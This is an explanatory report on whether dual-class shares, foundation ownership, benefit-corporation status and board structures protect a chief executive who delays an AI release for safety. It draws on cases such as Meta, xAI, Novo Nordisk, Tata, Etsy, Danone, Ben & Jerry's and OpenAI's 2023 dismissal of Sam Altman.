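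Zuckerberg spent tens of billions of dollars on the metaverse, a set of virtual worlds that few people used, and in 2022 Meta's shares lost about 64% of their value. He kept his job and went on funding the project. A chief executive without extra votes would have been in serious danger of losing the job after such a year.

Zuckerberg did make concessions. Meta cut 11,000 jobs in November 2022, and he made efficiency the company's theme for 2023. Investors could not remove him, but he still cared about their complaints and the value of his own shares. If he began a costly pause in AI development, he would probably keep his job and decide how long to continue based on how much he was willing to lose.

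Unlike Zuckerberg, Musk would be hard to remove even without any extra votes. With one vote per share, his 42% stake in SpaceX would give him 42% of the votes. In a contested election with every share voting, his opponents would need the support of about

42 / 58 = 72%

of everyone else's shares just to match him. The ten-vote shares turn a very difficult campaign into an impossible one.

A company's charter can also allow only holders of high-vote shares to remove a particular executive. Such a clause would add little to Musk's job security now, since he can already elect every director. It would matter if he sold enough shares to lose his majority of the total vote but still held most of the high-vote shares. He might then be secure in his job even though other shareholders could outvote him on everything else.

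Musk thinks votes matter. Tesla, the carmaker he also runs, has only one class of shares, and in 2025 he asked for more control over it. He said on an earnings call that "I just don't feel comfortable building a robot army here" if shareholders could then oust him on the advice of the firms that recommend how to vote. He doesn't have that worry at SpaceX, and could pause xAI's training for a year.

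Adams and Ferreira suggest that length of tenure may be the wrong thing to measure, because founders might value extra votes mainly for the freedom to carry out their plans while in office. This seems right for a slowdown. A founder without control who keeps the job after a delay by promising the board never to repeat it can't slow down again without breaking that promise, which Zuckerberg and Musk would not have to make.

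### Why Demis Hassabis has no such protection

The people who run AI laboratories often do not control the companies that own them. Zuckerberg can dismiss the head of Meta's AI research, and Musk can dismiss whoever manages xAI for him. If either executive held back a model against Zuckerberg's or Musk's wishes, they would have less protection than the chief executive of an ordinary public company, who answers to a whole board rather than to one person.

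Google DeepMind is the most important case. Demis Hassabis, its co-founder and chief executive, sold the company to Google in 2014 and now runs a division of Alphabet, reporting to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Pichai answers to a board that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, can together elect because their ten-vote shares carry slightly more than half of the votes. Page and Brin gave up their executive jobs in 2019 and kept their shares, much like the founders in Aran and colleagues' study who left the job but kept their votes.

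Alphabet's dual-class shares could still help Hassabis indirectly. If he delayed a model and Pichai, Page and Brin agreed, outside shareholders could complain about the lost revenue but would have no realistic way to win a board majority and overrule them. If those three disagreed with Hassabis, the shares would not protect him. Alphabet could replace him without a shareholder vote. It could also keep him and order the release, which the shareholders of an independent company normally cannot do.

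DeepMind's leaders spent years trying to negotiate more autonomy from Google. Parmy Olson reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in May 2021 that they had sought an independent legal structure, like those nonprofit groups use, because they thought a single company should not control the powerful AI they were working on. Google ended the talks that spring. By then it had owned DeepMind for seven years, and DeepMind's leaders had little to bargain with because they depended on Google for money and computing power.

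Anthropic's founders, who hold a bare majority of the votes on most matters, settled who would control the company before selling shares to the public. Hassabis and his co-founders tried to do this for DeepMind after they had sold the whole company. In April 2023 Alphabet merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined group. His job became much larger, but he gained no new protection against being removed.

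## Do foundation owners stand by their chief executives?

Founders with extra votes eventually retire, die or sell their shares, and any slowdown they were protecting then depends on someone else. Some avoid this by giving their controlling stake to a foundation, an arrangement most common in Denmark. Foundation-owned Danish companies replace their managers somewhat less often than similar companies, but most or all of that difference disappears after a company loses money. In 2025 the foundation that controls Novo Nordisk, the maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, pressed for a new chief executive and then replaced most of the board.

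### An owner without owners

Researchers call a foundation that controls a business an *industrial foundation*. *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2013) describes the Danish version. The founder irrevocably transfers shares in the company to the foundation, and a charter sets out the foundation's purposes. A board of directors runs the foundation and generally elects its own members, although some charters reserve a seat for the founder's family or let an outside body choose. For example, the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the board of the Carlsberg Foundation, which controls the brewer. A foundation cannot distribute profits to the people who run it, and its directors receive a fixed fee, with no shares or bonuses.

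Such a foundation often has most of the votes on a much smaller share of the equity. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has 77% of Novo Nordisk's votes and only about 28% of its capital, BNN Bloomberg reports. An activist who won over every other shareholder would still lose, with 23% of the votes.

Neither the foundation nor outside investors can change Novo Nordisk's articles alone. According to the company's *Corporate governance*, a simple majority passes most resolutions, but changing the articles requires two-thirds of the votes cast and two-thirds of the capital represented. Outside investors don't have enough votes, and the foundation doesn't hold enough of the capital. At a meeting with every share represented, the foundation would need the support of the holders of another 39% of the capital. Outside investors can therefore block changes to the articles, but they have no power over who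 runs the company.

They cannot replace the foundation's board either, because a foundation has no shareholders whose votes an activist could win. When Hansmann and Thomsen wrote, private parties generally could not sue a foundation's directors for mismanagement. Two government offices checked that foundations obeyed the law and their charters, but could not intervene in business decisions and could replace a board only for gross violations.

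An American company would have trouble copying the Danish model directly. Since 1969, tax law has effectively prevented private foundations from owning more than 20% of a company's voting shares. The trust that controls Hershey, the chocolate maker, is a rare holdover from before that law.

### Fewer departures, until the company loses money

In *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) compared 394 Danish foundation-owned firms with about 50,000 firms that had other kinds of owners between 2003 and 2012. They counted the top managers, including chief executives, who left each firm in a year. The average foundation-owned firm lost 0.13 managers a year, compared with 0.07 for the average firm in the other group.

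After adjusting for the number of managers, size, profits, industry and year, the researchers found fewer departures at foundation-owned firms. Without these adjustments, foundations look like the less loyal owners, but their firms are much bigger, with 817 employees on average compared with 38, and have more managers who could leave.

The statistical model also estimates how much more strongly foundation-owned firms react to a loss in the previous year. Adding this to the basic effect of foundation ownership gives the difference after a bad year. In the comparison with all other firms, it comes to

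−0.070 + 0.086 = +0.016

departures per firm per year, so foundation-owned firms lose slightly more managers after a loss than similar firms do. The table gives the same calculation for each of the three comparison groups.

| Foundation-owned firms compared with | Departures after a year without a loss | Departures after a loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| All other firms | 0.070 fewer | 0.016 more |
| Other large firms | 0.077 fewer | 0.022 fewer |
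| Family-owned firms | 0.027 fewer | 0.074 more |

The stronger reaction to losses was statistically significant in the first and third comparisons, but not among large firms, which are the most relevant to an AI company. Thomsen and colleagues suggest that family owners are slow to act after a loss because they find it hard to dismiss themselves or their relatives.

An earlier paper by the same four researchers, *The Governance of Industrial Foundations* (Børsting, Kuhn and colleagues, 2014), had weaker results. It studied Danish companies with at least 20 employees between 2003 and 2011. Each year, between 230 and 319 of them had a foundation among their owners. At least one executive left in 15% of the years at foundation-owned companies and in 11% at the rest. For companies with at least 100 employees, the figure was 17% in both groups.

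After adjustments, the larger foundation-owned companies had about 22% lower odds of losing an executive. That would reduce a 17% yearly chance only to about 14%. For the full sample, the adjusted difference was too small to distinguish from zero. A financial loss more than doubled the odds of a departure, and foundation ownership did not reduce that increase.

Neither study separates dismissals from voluntary departures. A manager who stays longer at a foundation-owned company may simply like working there.

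Adjusting for the number of managers may also make the foundations look more loyal than they are. Børsting and colleagues warn that when a company replaces an executive within a year, their data count both the old and the new one. Turnover then makes the management team look larger, so adjusting for team size could remove some of the turnover being measured.

The studies also cannot show that foundation ownership causes managers to stay. Founders may choose it for companies that are already stable. They also tend to set up the foundation late, perhaps 30 years after starting the company, by which time many weaker companies have failed. Thomsen and colleagues acknowledge that stability could be partly a cause of foundation ownership. AI companies are much younger and need far more outside money than the businesses that founders usually hand over to foundations.

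Børsting and colleagues disclose that nine industrial foundations, including the Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg foundations, helped fund the wider research project. The researchers published results awkward for their funders, such as the higher unadjusted turnover and the sharp reaction to losses, but the 2018 paper's abstract mentions only that foundation-owned companies replace managers less often.

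### Close and distant foundations

How a foundation treats a chief executive depends partly on how closely its board is tied to the company. Hansmann and Thomsen studied 113 Danish foundation-owned companies between 2003 and 2008 and found that about 6.5% changed chief executive each year, compared with roughly 10% to 12% of large American companies. These figures also combine dismissals and retirements.

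Hansmann and Thomsen scored each foundation's *managerial distance* from its company, giving points for features such as having few directors in common with the company, sharing ownership with outside investors or having its own offices. Each extra point nearly doubled the odds that the company would change its chief executive in a given year. Poor profits had no significant effect on the chief executive's chances of staying when there was no distance, but profits mattered more as distance increased.

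In 60% of the companies, most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. These foundations would probably best protect a leader who slows down, because the people who would have to object to the delay may have approved it themselves. They would protect a failing leader just as well. Companies with more distant foundations were more profitable, with return on assets about one percentage point higher for each point on the scale.

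Novo Nordisk's foundation is a relatively distant owner. The company's shares trade on the stock exchange, outside investors own most of its capital, and the foundation controls other companies too. Novo Nordisk's chief executive could therefore expect the foundation to pay close attention to results.

### The Novo Nordisk Foundation loses patience

Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen became Novo Nordisk's chief executive in January 2017, and the company's market value more than tripled while he was in charge. But the shares fell steeply from mid-2024. Novo had pioneered weight-loss drugs, but its American rival Eli Lilly was winning the market, and Novo's own new drugs had setbacks in trials. By May 2025 the shares had lost 53% of their value in 12 months, Fortune reported.

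The foundation then raised the matter with the company. The two chairs discussed replacing the chief executive sooner and giving the foundation more board seats, according to the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Lars Rebien Sørensen to join the board of directors of Novo Nordisk*. That May the company announced that Jørgensen would leave by mutual agreement, citing the foundation's wish as one of the reasons. Lars Rebien Sørensen, the foundation's chair and a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk, joined the company's board as an observer.

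All this happened less than a year after the share price began to fall. In the United States, activist investors typically wait for six quarters of trailing performance before they begin a campaign, according to Lichtenberg. Foundation ownership did not give Jørgensen extra time, and may have left him with less.

His successor, Mike Doustdar, took over in August and planned to cut 11% of the workforce. The foundation backed him but sought changes to the board. The directors proposed adding a few people with new skills while keeping some continuity. The foundation wanted broader changes before the annual meeting in March 2026 (Novo Nordisk Foundation, 2025).

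On October 21, 2025, the company announced that the two sides could not agree and that its chair, Helge Lund, its vice chair and five independent directors would step down (Novo Nordisk, 2025). They were seven of the eight directors elected by shareholders. Sørensen complained that the board had been "perhaps too slow" to recognise changes in the American market, and told analysts that the two sides had disagreed about "speed and scope" (Hipwell and Parker, 2025, *Novo chairman to step down in board rift over pace of change*).

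Shareholders met on November 14 to elect replacement directors. Some investors protested that Sørensen would have too much power as chair of both the foundation and the company, but the foundation held 77% of the votes and elected him chair. Three other new directors joined the board with him. Only two of the five directors elected by shareholders now counted as independent, and the board said it would restore an independent majority the following March.

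Sørensen was still chair at the annual meeting that month, where he called 2025 a year of "profound transformation", according to Novo Nordisk (2026). In November 2026 the company raised its forecast for the year's adjusted sales and operating profit from a fall of up to 6% to a change of between −2% and +2%. The shares rose 4.5%, Morningstar's *Novo Nordisk Lifts Outlook as Rollout of Wegovy Weight-Loss Pill Continues* (2026) reports. Novo Nordisk's prospects have improved, but nobody can tell how they would look under Jørgensen or the old board.

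Jørgensen's career survived. B.T.'s *Lundbeck indstiller Lars Fruergaard som ny bestyrelsesformand* (2026) reports that Lundbeck, another Danish drug maker, nominated him in October 2026 to become its chair in 2027. The Lundbeck Foundation, which has a significant stake in the company, has hired Novo Nordisk's departing finance chief as its head, according to B.T.'s *Afgående Novo-direktør skal lede Lundbeckfonden* (2026). Hansmann and Thomsen wonder whether the Danish business world is so small that shared norms partly replace the financial incentives that motivate people elsewhere. If so, foundations might behave differently in a larger country.

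About two months after Doustdar became chief executive, the shares were down 56% over the year and investors were upset about the board, but they could not threaten his position while the foundation supported him. Jørgensen had the same protection for years. He lost the foundation's support under the same chair, Sørensen, who had led it since 2018.

The independent directors preferred gradual change, but the foundation insisted on moving faster, even though it had no shareholders of its own to satisfy. Its aims are philanthropic, yet it cited the share price when it called for a new chief executive. This is worrying for an AI company. If a safety delay put the company behind a competitor, a foundation that considered only the lost market position could also call for the leader to be replaced.

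### Tata Sons and Cyrus Mistry

Thomsen and colleagues also count Tata, the Indian conglomerate, as foundation-owned. Charitable trusts own about 66% of Tata Sons, the group's holding company, so they have a majority even without extra votes. Tata Sons' articles of association also gave the trusts' nominees on the board a collective veto over its decisions.

Cyrus Mistry became executive chair of Tata Sons, the top job in the group, in December 2012. On October 24, 2016, the board abruptly removed him. His predecessor, Ratan Tata, who also chaired the main trusts, replaced him as interim chair. Mistry's family was the largest outside shareholder in Tata Sons, but its stake of about 18% was far too small to keep him in the job. The independent directors of Indian Hotels, one of the group's listed companies, publicly supported him, but that didn't save his position either.

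Mistry challenged his removal in court. An appeals tribunal ordered his reinstatement in December 2019, but India's Supreme Court ruled for Tata Sons in March 2021. Even if he had won, his successor would have had more than four years to reverse any slowdown Mistry had started in 2016.

The two sides gave different reasons for the dismissal. Tata Sons said the board had lost confidence in Mistry. Mistry said he had inherited several businesses with heavy losses, had warned that they might require write-downs of about $18 billion, and had faced interference from people connected to the trusts.

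If Mistry's account is right, he was trying to accept large losses early for the group's long-term health, much like a chief executive who accepts losses from a safety delay, and the trusts were not patient with him. Tata Sons' account, if correct, means the trusts removed a leader who was doing the job badly. Under either account, Mistry lost his job because he lost the controlling owner's support, and no outside investor had to campaign against him.

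Novo Nordisk and Tata show that a foundation can turn on its chief executive, and that neither independent directors nor a large outside shareholder can stop it. They don't show how often this happens, because both cases are well known only because the owner and the leader fell out in public. A foundation that quietly supports its chief executive through several bad years rarely makes the news.

### What a charter would need to include

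An ordinary industrial foundation's charter gives its directors little reason to support a costly safety delay. Thomsen and colleagues report that charters typically make owning the company the foundation's main objective, and Børsting and colleagues add that many also call for the company's survival and growth. Under such a charter, directors could defend a delay that prevented an accident from ruining the company, but could less easily defend one that mostly protected the public while competitors took the company's customers.

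The charter would therefore have to put public safety ahead of growth, the foundation's own wealth and, in the worst case, the company's survival. Danish foundations must preserve their capital, much of which is shares in the company. If a delay took $10 billion off the value of a company like Novo Nordisk, a foundation with 28% of the equity would lose $2.8 billion. The OpenAI Foundation has a similar stake in its company, while Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has votes but no equity.

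A general commitment to the public good would probably not be enough. Of the features Hansmann and Thomsen examined, whether a foundation had a general charitable purpose explained the least about its company's performance. They suggest that a charter's stated purpose may influence a company's behaviour too little to notice.

A more useful clause would describe a specific situation, such as tests showing that a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon and that its safeguards did not reliably prevent this. The charter could then require the foundation to support withholding the model until the safeguards worked, and forbid it from replacing the chief executive or directors because of the resulting losses. The foundation could still remove them for misconduct or for failures unrelated to the delay.

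Someone other than the chief executive would have to confirm the test results. Otherwise, any leader with a late or disappointing product could call it dangerous and become impossible to dismiss. The same clause could require the foundation to remove a chief executive who released the model despite the results, so that it would protect the decision to slow down no matter who held the job.

Money would still be a problem. Foundation-owned companies prefer to pay for growth out of their own earnings, because selling new shares could dilute the foundation's control. Børsting and colleagues think this explains why these companies have so little patience with managers who lose money. An AI company that relies on investors for its next data centre would be in an even weaker position. The foundation would need reserves for a delay and a charter that allowed it to spend them.

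A foundation board that elects its own members can gradually fill up with people who care more about growth, and the foundation's promise to support a delay is hard to enforce if outsiders cannot sue. To guard against this, the founder could let an independent scientific body appoint some of the directors, as the Carlsberg Foundation does, and give a named outsider the right to take the foundation to court.

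## Does a legal duty to the public protect a chief executive?

Founders can write a public purpose into their company's charter and make the directors legally responsible for it, without giving any votes to a foundation. Delaware's public benefit corporations work this way. The duty helps a board that already supports its chief executive by making a costly slowdown easier to defend in court, but it does little for a chief executive whose board or shareholders want someone else. Etsy, Danone and Ben & Jerry's had formal commitments to a social mission, and each lost a chief executive closely identified with it.

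### What directors owe, and to whom

A benefit corporation's charter must name at least one specific public benefit. Anthropic's is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...", as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* reports. The Delaware Code does not set how much weight directors must give to that benefit, to shareholders' returns and to the people the company affects. (OpenAI's directors have a stricter rule for safety decisions.)

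Suppose the board of an AI company holds back a finished model for six months, at a cost of $1 billion, because tests suggest it is dangerous. The directors have done their duty if they were informed, were disinterested, and did not make a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A shareholder who sued over the lost billion would almost certainly lose if the directors had studied the test results and none stood to gain personally from the delay.

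The same test would protect a board that released the model and dismissed the chief executive for objecting. The directors could say they had considered the danger and thought the benefits to users and shareholders outweighed it. Owning a lot of the company's stock would not by itself give them a conflict of interest under the statute. Directors of a benefit corporation may therefore slow down, but they aren't required to do so or to keep a chief executive who wants to.

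People whom a reckless release would endanger cannot sue the directors for neglecting this duty. Only shareholders can, and they need to hold at least 2% of the shares between them. At a listed company, $2 million worth of stock is enough if that is less than 2%. The two thresholds meet at a company worth $100 million:

2% × $100 million = $2 million

At a listed company worth $1 trillion, a 2% stake would be worth $20 billion, but plaintiffs would need only $2 million in shares to sue. A charity or a few well-paid employees could afford that stake and sue a board that ignored safety. An investor who thought the board cared too much about safety could also sue, and both suits would face the same test, which is lenient toward the board.

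Even directors who failed to balance the three interests would rarely have to pay damages. Unless they had a conflict of interest, Delaware law doesn't treat the failure as bad faith, so they keep the protection from damages that many companies write into their charters.

Shareholders may also struggle to find out how well the board is doing. The company must send them a statement on its public benefit at least every two years, but the directors choose the standards for measuring progress. The company doesn't have to publish the statement unless its charter or bylaws require it.

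### How much freedom an ordinary board already has

Directors of ordinary Delaware corporations can also accept large short-term losses. Under the *business judgment rule*, courts do not second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, on reasonable information and without a conflict of interest. To win, a shareholder usually has to show gross negligence, which the Delaware court opinion *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (Cook, 2026) likens to recklessness.

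An ordinary board could defend most safety delays under this rule by arguing that an accident would bring lawsuits, frighten away customers and provoke regulation, so waiting was good for the company's long-term value. A court would be unlikely to reject that argument.

The difference matters when a slowdown will never pay for itself. Directors of an ordinary corporation may consider the public's interests only as a means of benefiting shareholders. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta shareholder argued that because most investors own shares in many companies, Meta's directors should count the harm Meta did to the rest of the economy. The court rejected this, holding that directors serve shareholders as owners of that particular company. On this reasoning, an ordinary board could not justify a delay by arguing that it protected shareholders' other investments from a disaster.

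An ordinary board also takes a legal risk if it admits to putting the public ahead of shareholders. In 2010 a Delaware judge struck down a defence that the founders of Craigslist had adopted against eBay, a minority shareholder. The founders said they wanted to preserve the site's public-service culture, but the judge did not accept this as a reason for a for-profit corporation to resist a shareholder. A benefit corporation's directors can say openly that a delay will cost shareholders money and that public safety is worth it. But most ordinary boards can avoid the problem by choosing their words carefully, so a benefit corporation's legal advantage is small for a delay of a few months.

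The advantage is greater if the company has to sell itself. An ordinary board that sells control must seek the best price for shareholders, a rule known as *Revlon* after a 1986 case. In July 2026 Cook, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, ruled for the first time that directors of a benefit corporation do not have this duty. An AI company that ran out of money during a long pause could therefore accept a lower bid from a buyer that promised to continue the pause. Cook left open whether courts should still examine such a sale more closely than an ordinary business decision.

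The case itself gives little reason to think that benefit corporation status protects chief executives. MPower Financing, a benefit corporation that lends to international students, urgently needed cash in January 2025 to satisfy the terms of its existing loans. Two of its lenders, which already owned 25.5% of its shares, offered emergency funding. In return, they wanted to convert nearly $109 million of debt into shares at a price eventually set at $2.25 each, compared with the $15.50 investors had paid in 2021. The deal would raise the lenders' stake to about 85% and leave all other shareholders with about 15%.

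Holders of more than half of MPower's stock objected to the deal and asked for a vote. The chief executive, Manu Smadja, also thought the deal should require shareholder approval. A committee of three independent directors went ahead with it anyway. The deal gave the two lenders the right to appoint seven directors, and MPower now needs written consent from both to hire or fire managers.

Some shareholders sued, and Cook dismissed the case. They conceded that the committee was disinterested and complained only that it should have looked harder for a better price, which concerned just one of the three interests the committee had to balance. The benefit corporation statute thus protected directors who had given two lenders a veto over management. An AI company that ran out of cash during a slowdown could make a similar bargain with the same legal protection.

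### Dropping the status

Shareholders can also abolish the duty. Until 2020, a Delaware company needed the votes of two-thirds of its outstanding shares to become a benefit corporation or to stop being one. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2020) reports that a simple majority is now enough for either change. The 2020 law also removed dissenting shareholders' right to demand that the company buy them out at a court-set value, according to Potter Anderson's *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations* (2020).

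Legislators made these changes to encourage companies to adopt the status, but the changes made it just as easy to drop. The board must first propose dropping it, which is little obstacle to a majority of shareholders, who can elect directors willing to do so. A founder with 63.8% of the votes could elect those directors and approve the change alone. A charter can require a larger vote, and founders who want the duty to outlast them would need that requirement.

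Musk's xAI gave up its status as a benefit corporation, and hardly anyone noticed. Musk set up the company with that status in Nevada in 2023, which meant an outsider had to assess its effect on society every year and xAI had to publish a report, according to The Decoder. State records show that xAI ended the status in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. A year later, Musk's lawyer was still calling xAI a benefit corporation in court filings against OpenAI, apparently unaware of the change. xAI never published an impact report, according to Dailymotion's summary of CNBC's reporting.

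xAI's case is good evidence that a controller can easily drop the legal duty to the public. It is much weaker evidence about whether the duty restrains a company while it lasts, because xAI had it for little more than a year and Musk's control made a challenge from other shareholders unlikely.

### Etsy and Danone: poor results and a social mission

Statistics can't yet show whether benefit corporations treat their chief executives differently. The law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen Delaware benefit corporations that are listed or soon will be. At the ordinary dismissal rate of about 4% a year, 24 companies would dismiss

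24 × 0.04 ≈ 1

chief executive a year. If the status halved that rate, a study lasting ten years would expect to find about five dismissals in place of ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The best-known cases therefore carry more weight than they should, and none of them involves a Delaware benefit corporation.

People often confuse B Corps with benefit corporations. B Corp certification is a private label from B Lab, a nonprofit that assesses companies' social and environmental performance. B Lab expects a company's directors to have a legal duty to consider everyone their decisions affect, but it accepts different legal forms. It can withdraw its label from a company that falls short, but it has no vote on who runs the company.

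Etsy, the online marketplace for handmade goods, was an ordinary Delaware corporation with B Corp certification. It listed in 2015 at $16 a share and lost money in 2015 and 2016. By spring 2017, its shares were trading well below the listing price. On May 2, 2017, Etsy replaced its chief executive, Chad Dickerson, with one of its directors, Josh Silverman, and announced about 80 job cuts. The same day, the hedge fund Black-and-White Capital, which owned about 2% of the shares, publicly criticised Etsy's spending and urged it to consider a sale.

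Etsy's poor results are enough to explain why Dickerson was replaced. The mission probably still counted against him, since investors who thought Etsy spent too freely could cite its generous treatment of staff as part of the problem. This fits what Hubbard and colleagues found at larger companies, where a good social record made a chief executive's dismissal more likely when the shares were doing badly.

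Etsy gave up its certification later that year. To keep it, Etsy would have had to become a benefit corporation under B Lab's rules. That required a two-thirds shareholder vote at the time, and the new management chose not to seek one. Etsy's shares rose more than tenfold by early 2021, so shareholders had little reason to regret the change, even if it hurt the mission.

Danone, the French food company, had gone further than Etsy by changing its legal form. In June 2020, more than 99% of the votes at its annual meeting were for becoming an *entreprise à mission*, a status France had created in 2019. A company with this status writes social and environmental goals into its articles. A committee monitors its progress towards them, and an independent body has to check the results. Emmanuel Faber, Danone's chair and chief executive, told the shareholders they had toppled a statue of Milton Friedman,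 the economist who argued that a company's social responsibility was to increase its profits.

Danone's board removed Faber less than nine months later. The company's shares had fallen by about a quarter in 2020, as the pandemic hurt its sales of bottled water, and had done worse than those of its main competitors. Two investors, Bluebell Capital Partners and Artisan Partners, campaigned for new leadership. On March 1, 2021, the board announced that Faber would give up the chief executive's job but stay on as chair. That did not satisfy the critics, and two weeks later the board removed him from both posts.

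Money and management style seem to have mattered more in Faber's departure than hostility to Danone's mission. Bluebell complained that he had failed to balance sustainability with returns to shareholders, which is close to accusing him of doing the mission badly. Some directors had also fallen out with him over a reorganisation. The activists did not ask Danone to abandon its new status, and the company kept it after he left.

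Danone is the more worrying of the two cases for a chief executive who slows down. Nearly all the shareholders had endorsed the mission, but that did not keep Faber in his job through even one bad year. In a dispute over a safety delay, investors could likewise agree that safety matters, say that the chief executive had handled it clumsily, and hire someone who would release the model sooner under the same charter.

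### Ben & Jerry's: a mission without bad results

Ben & Jerry's is different because its chief executive, David Stever, seems to have been doing reasonably well. The consumer goods group Unilever bought the Vermont ice cream maker outright in 2000. Ben & Jerry's received B Corp certification in 2012 but is not a Delaware benefit corporation. Its main protection was the merger agreement, which gave it an unusual board.

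B Lab's *How can Ben & Jerry's be a Certified B Corporation* reproduces the terms. Seven of the 11 board seats went to independent directors, who chose their own successors. Unilever could remove one of them only if most of them asked it to. The board had primary responsibility for the social mission and could block products or marketing that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's essential character. Unilever had the final say over the annual business plan. It could also appoint and remove the chief executive after consulting a board committee in good faith, though B Lab noted at the time that this duty to consult did not guarantee any particular outcome.

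On March 3, 2025, Unilever told Ben & Jerry's independent directors that it was replacing the chief executive, Stever, who had worked at Ben & Jerry's for 34 years (Fortune, 2025). In their lawsuit, the directors said Unilever objected to his support for the company's political activism. They also said Unilever had announced the decision before the committee existed and then given the board four days to respond, according to WBHM's *Ben & Jerry’s alleges its CEO was fired over its political activism*.

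Good Morning America's *Ben & Jerry’s says CEO ousted by parent company Unilever over political stances* reports that Unilever replied that it had tried to consult the board and that the decision was Unilever's. By August 2026, Unilever was saying that Stever had resigned voluntarily, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). Both accounts could be true, since executives who learn they are about to be replaced often resign.

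In the lawsuit, the directors also claim that Ben & Jerry's had outperformed the rest of Unilever's ice cream business under Stever. The other brands may have been doing poorly, but Unilever does not appear to have publicly blamed his results. Ben & Jerry's and Unilever had been fighting since 2021, when the brand announced that it would end its sales in the occupied West Bank, according to Claims Journal. Hostility to the mission is a more plausible reason for the change here than in the other two cases, though no court has found that it was the reason.

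The directors' own protection did not last much longer. Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in 2025 as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, and that December Anuradha Mittal, the chair of the independent board, lost her seat. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reports that by late January 2026 she and five others on the eight-member board had gone, leaving two directors with links to Magnum and Unilever. Three of the six, including Mittal, had exceeded a new nine-year term limit that applied retroactively. Magnum had found a way to clear the board even though the merger agreement denied it the power to remove directors.

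On August 21, 2026, a federal judge dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. The agreement made the independent directors responsible for the mission but did not allow them to sue on the company's behalf (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*). The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules. Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new directors to the independent board and signalled that it would replace its charitable foundation. Co-founder Ben Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*) that the appointments were improper. A company spokesperson said they followed the merger agreement.

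The agreement might have protected Stever if it had required Unilever to get the independent directors' consent before removing him, and had allowed those directors to sue on the company's behalf when Unilever ignored them. An AI company that sold itself to a larger one would need both terms in writing before the sale.

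## What did OpenAI's attempt to dismiss Sam Altman show?

OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive without anyone else's consent, a power that Ben & Jerry's independent directors lacked. They dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, but by the night of November 21 they had agreed to reinstate him. In between, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered them jobs.

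OpenAI's board acted against a leader whom staff and investors wanted to keep, which is the opposite of the situation in a safety slowdown. They would probably accept a short delay under a leader they liked, but they would have strong financial reasons to turn against one who stopped for a year.

### From dismissal to return

In 2023 a charity, OpenAI, Inc., governed the whole organisation through a board of six. Its members were Altman, Greg Brockman (the company's president), Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The independent directors held no equity in the company, according to OpenAI (2023).

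*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that on Thursday, November 16, those four signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They told Murati that night, and told Altman and the public at about noon on Friday. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars but had no seat on the board. Murati told its chief executive, Satya Nadella, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman found out, according to GeekWire, which examined more than 200 court documents. The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company within hours. Several researchers followed him.

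By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and his colleagues. That weekend OpenAI's directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over. The talks ended quickly. Sutskever testified that he opposed the idea and that the other directors were much more supportive, especially Toner. In a post quoted by the Marketing AI Institute, Toner denied arranging the call with Anthropic and disputed that the other directors had supported a merger.

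On Sunday the directors said they stood by their decision. They replaced Murati, who was by then working to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Nadella responded by announcing that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team. In a statement that Microsoft (2023) published two days later, Altman said he had decided on Sunday evening to accept.

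More than 750 employees, about 90% of the company, signed a letter threatening to follow Altman. Murati signed first. Fortune (2026) reports that Sutskever signed three days after dismissing Altman, and later testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* says that Shear, whom the directors had just hired, threatened to resign unless they showed him evidence of wrongdoing.

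The two sides settled on Tuesday night. Altman returned as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, the technology executive Bret Taylor and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers. OpenAI announced that Microsoft would receive a non-voting observer's seat. The departing directors obtained an outside review of the affair and kept Altman off the board, but he rejoined it less than four months later.

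The three independent directors could have refused to leave, since they were still a majority of the four remaining board members after Sutskever changed sides. But they would then have controlled a company with hardly any employees. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and Toner replied that this would be consistent with its mission. If that account is right, the board gave way within days even though at least one director was willing to consider enormous losses.

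Altman wrote afterwards that OpenAI had not lost a single employee. The 750 staff who threatened to leave never had to do it, so no one can know how many would have left.

### Why the directors dismissed him

The board's announcement gave one reason, which was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It contained no examples.

The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor told reporters that the review also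 found the old board had acted in good faith, according to the Daily Journal.

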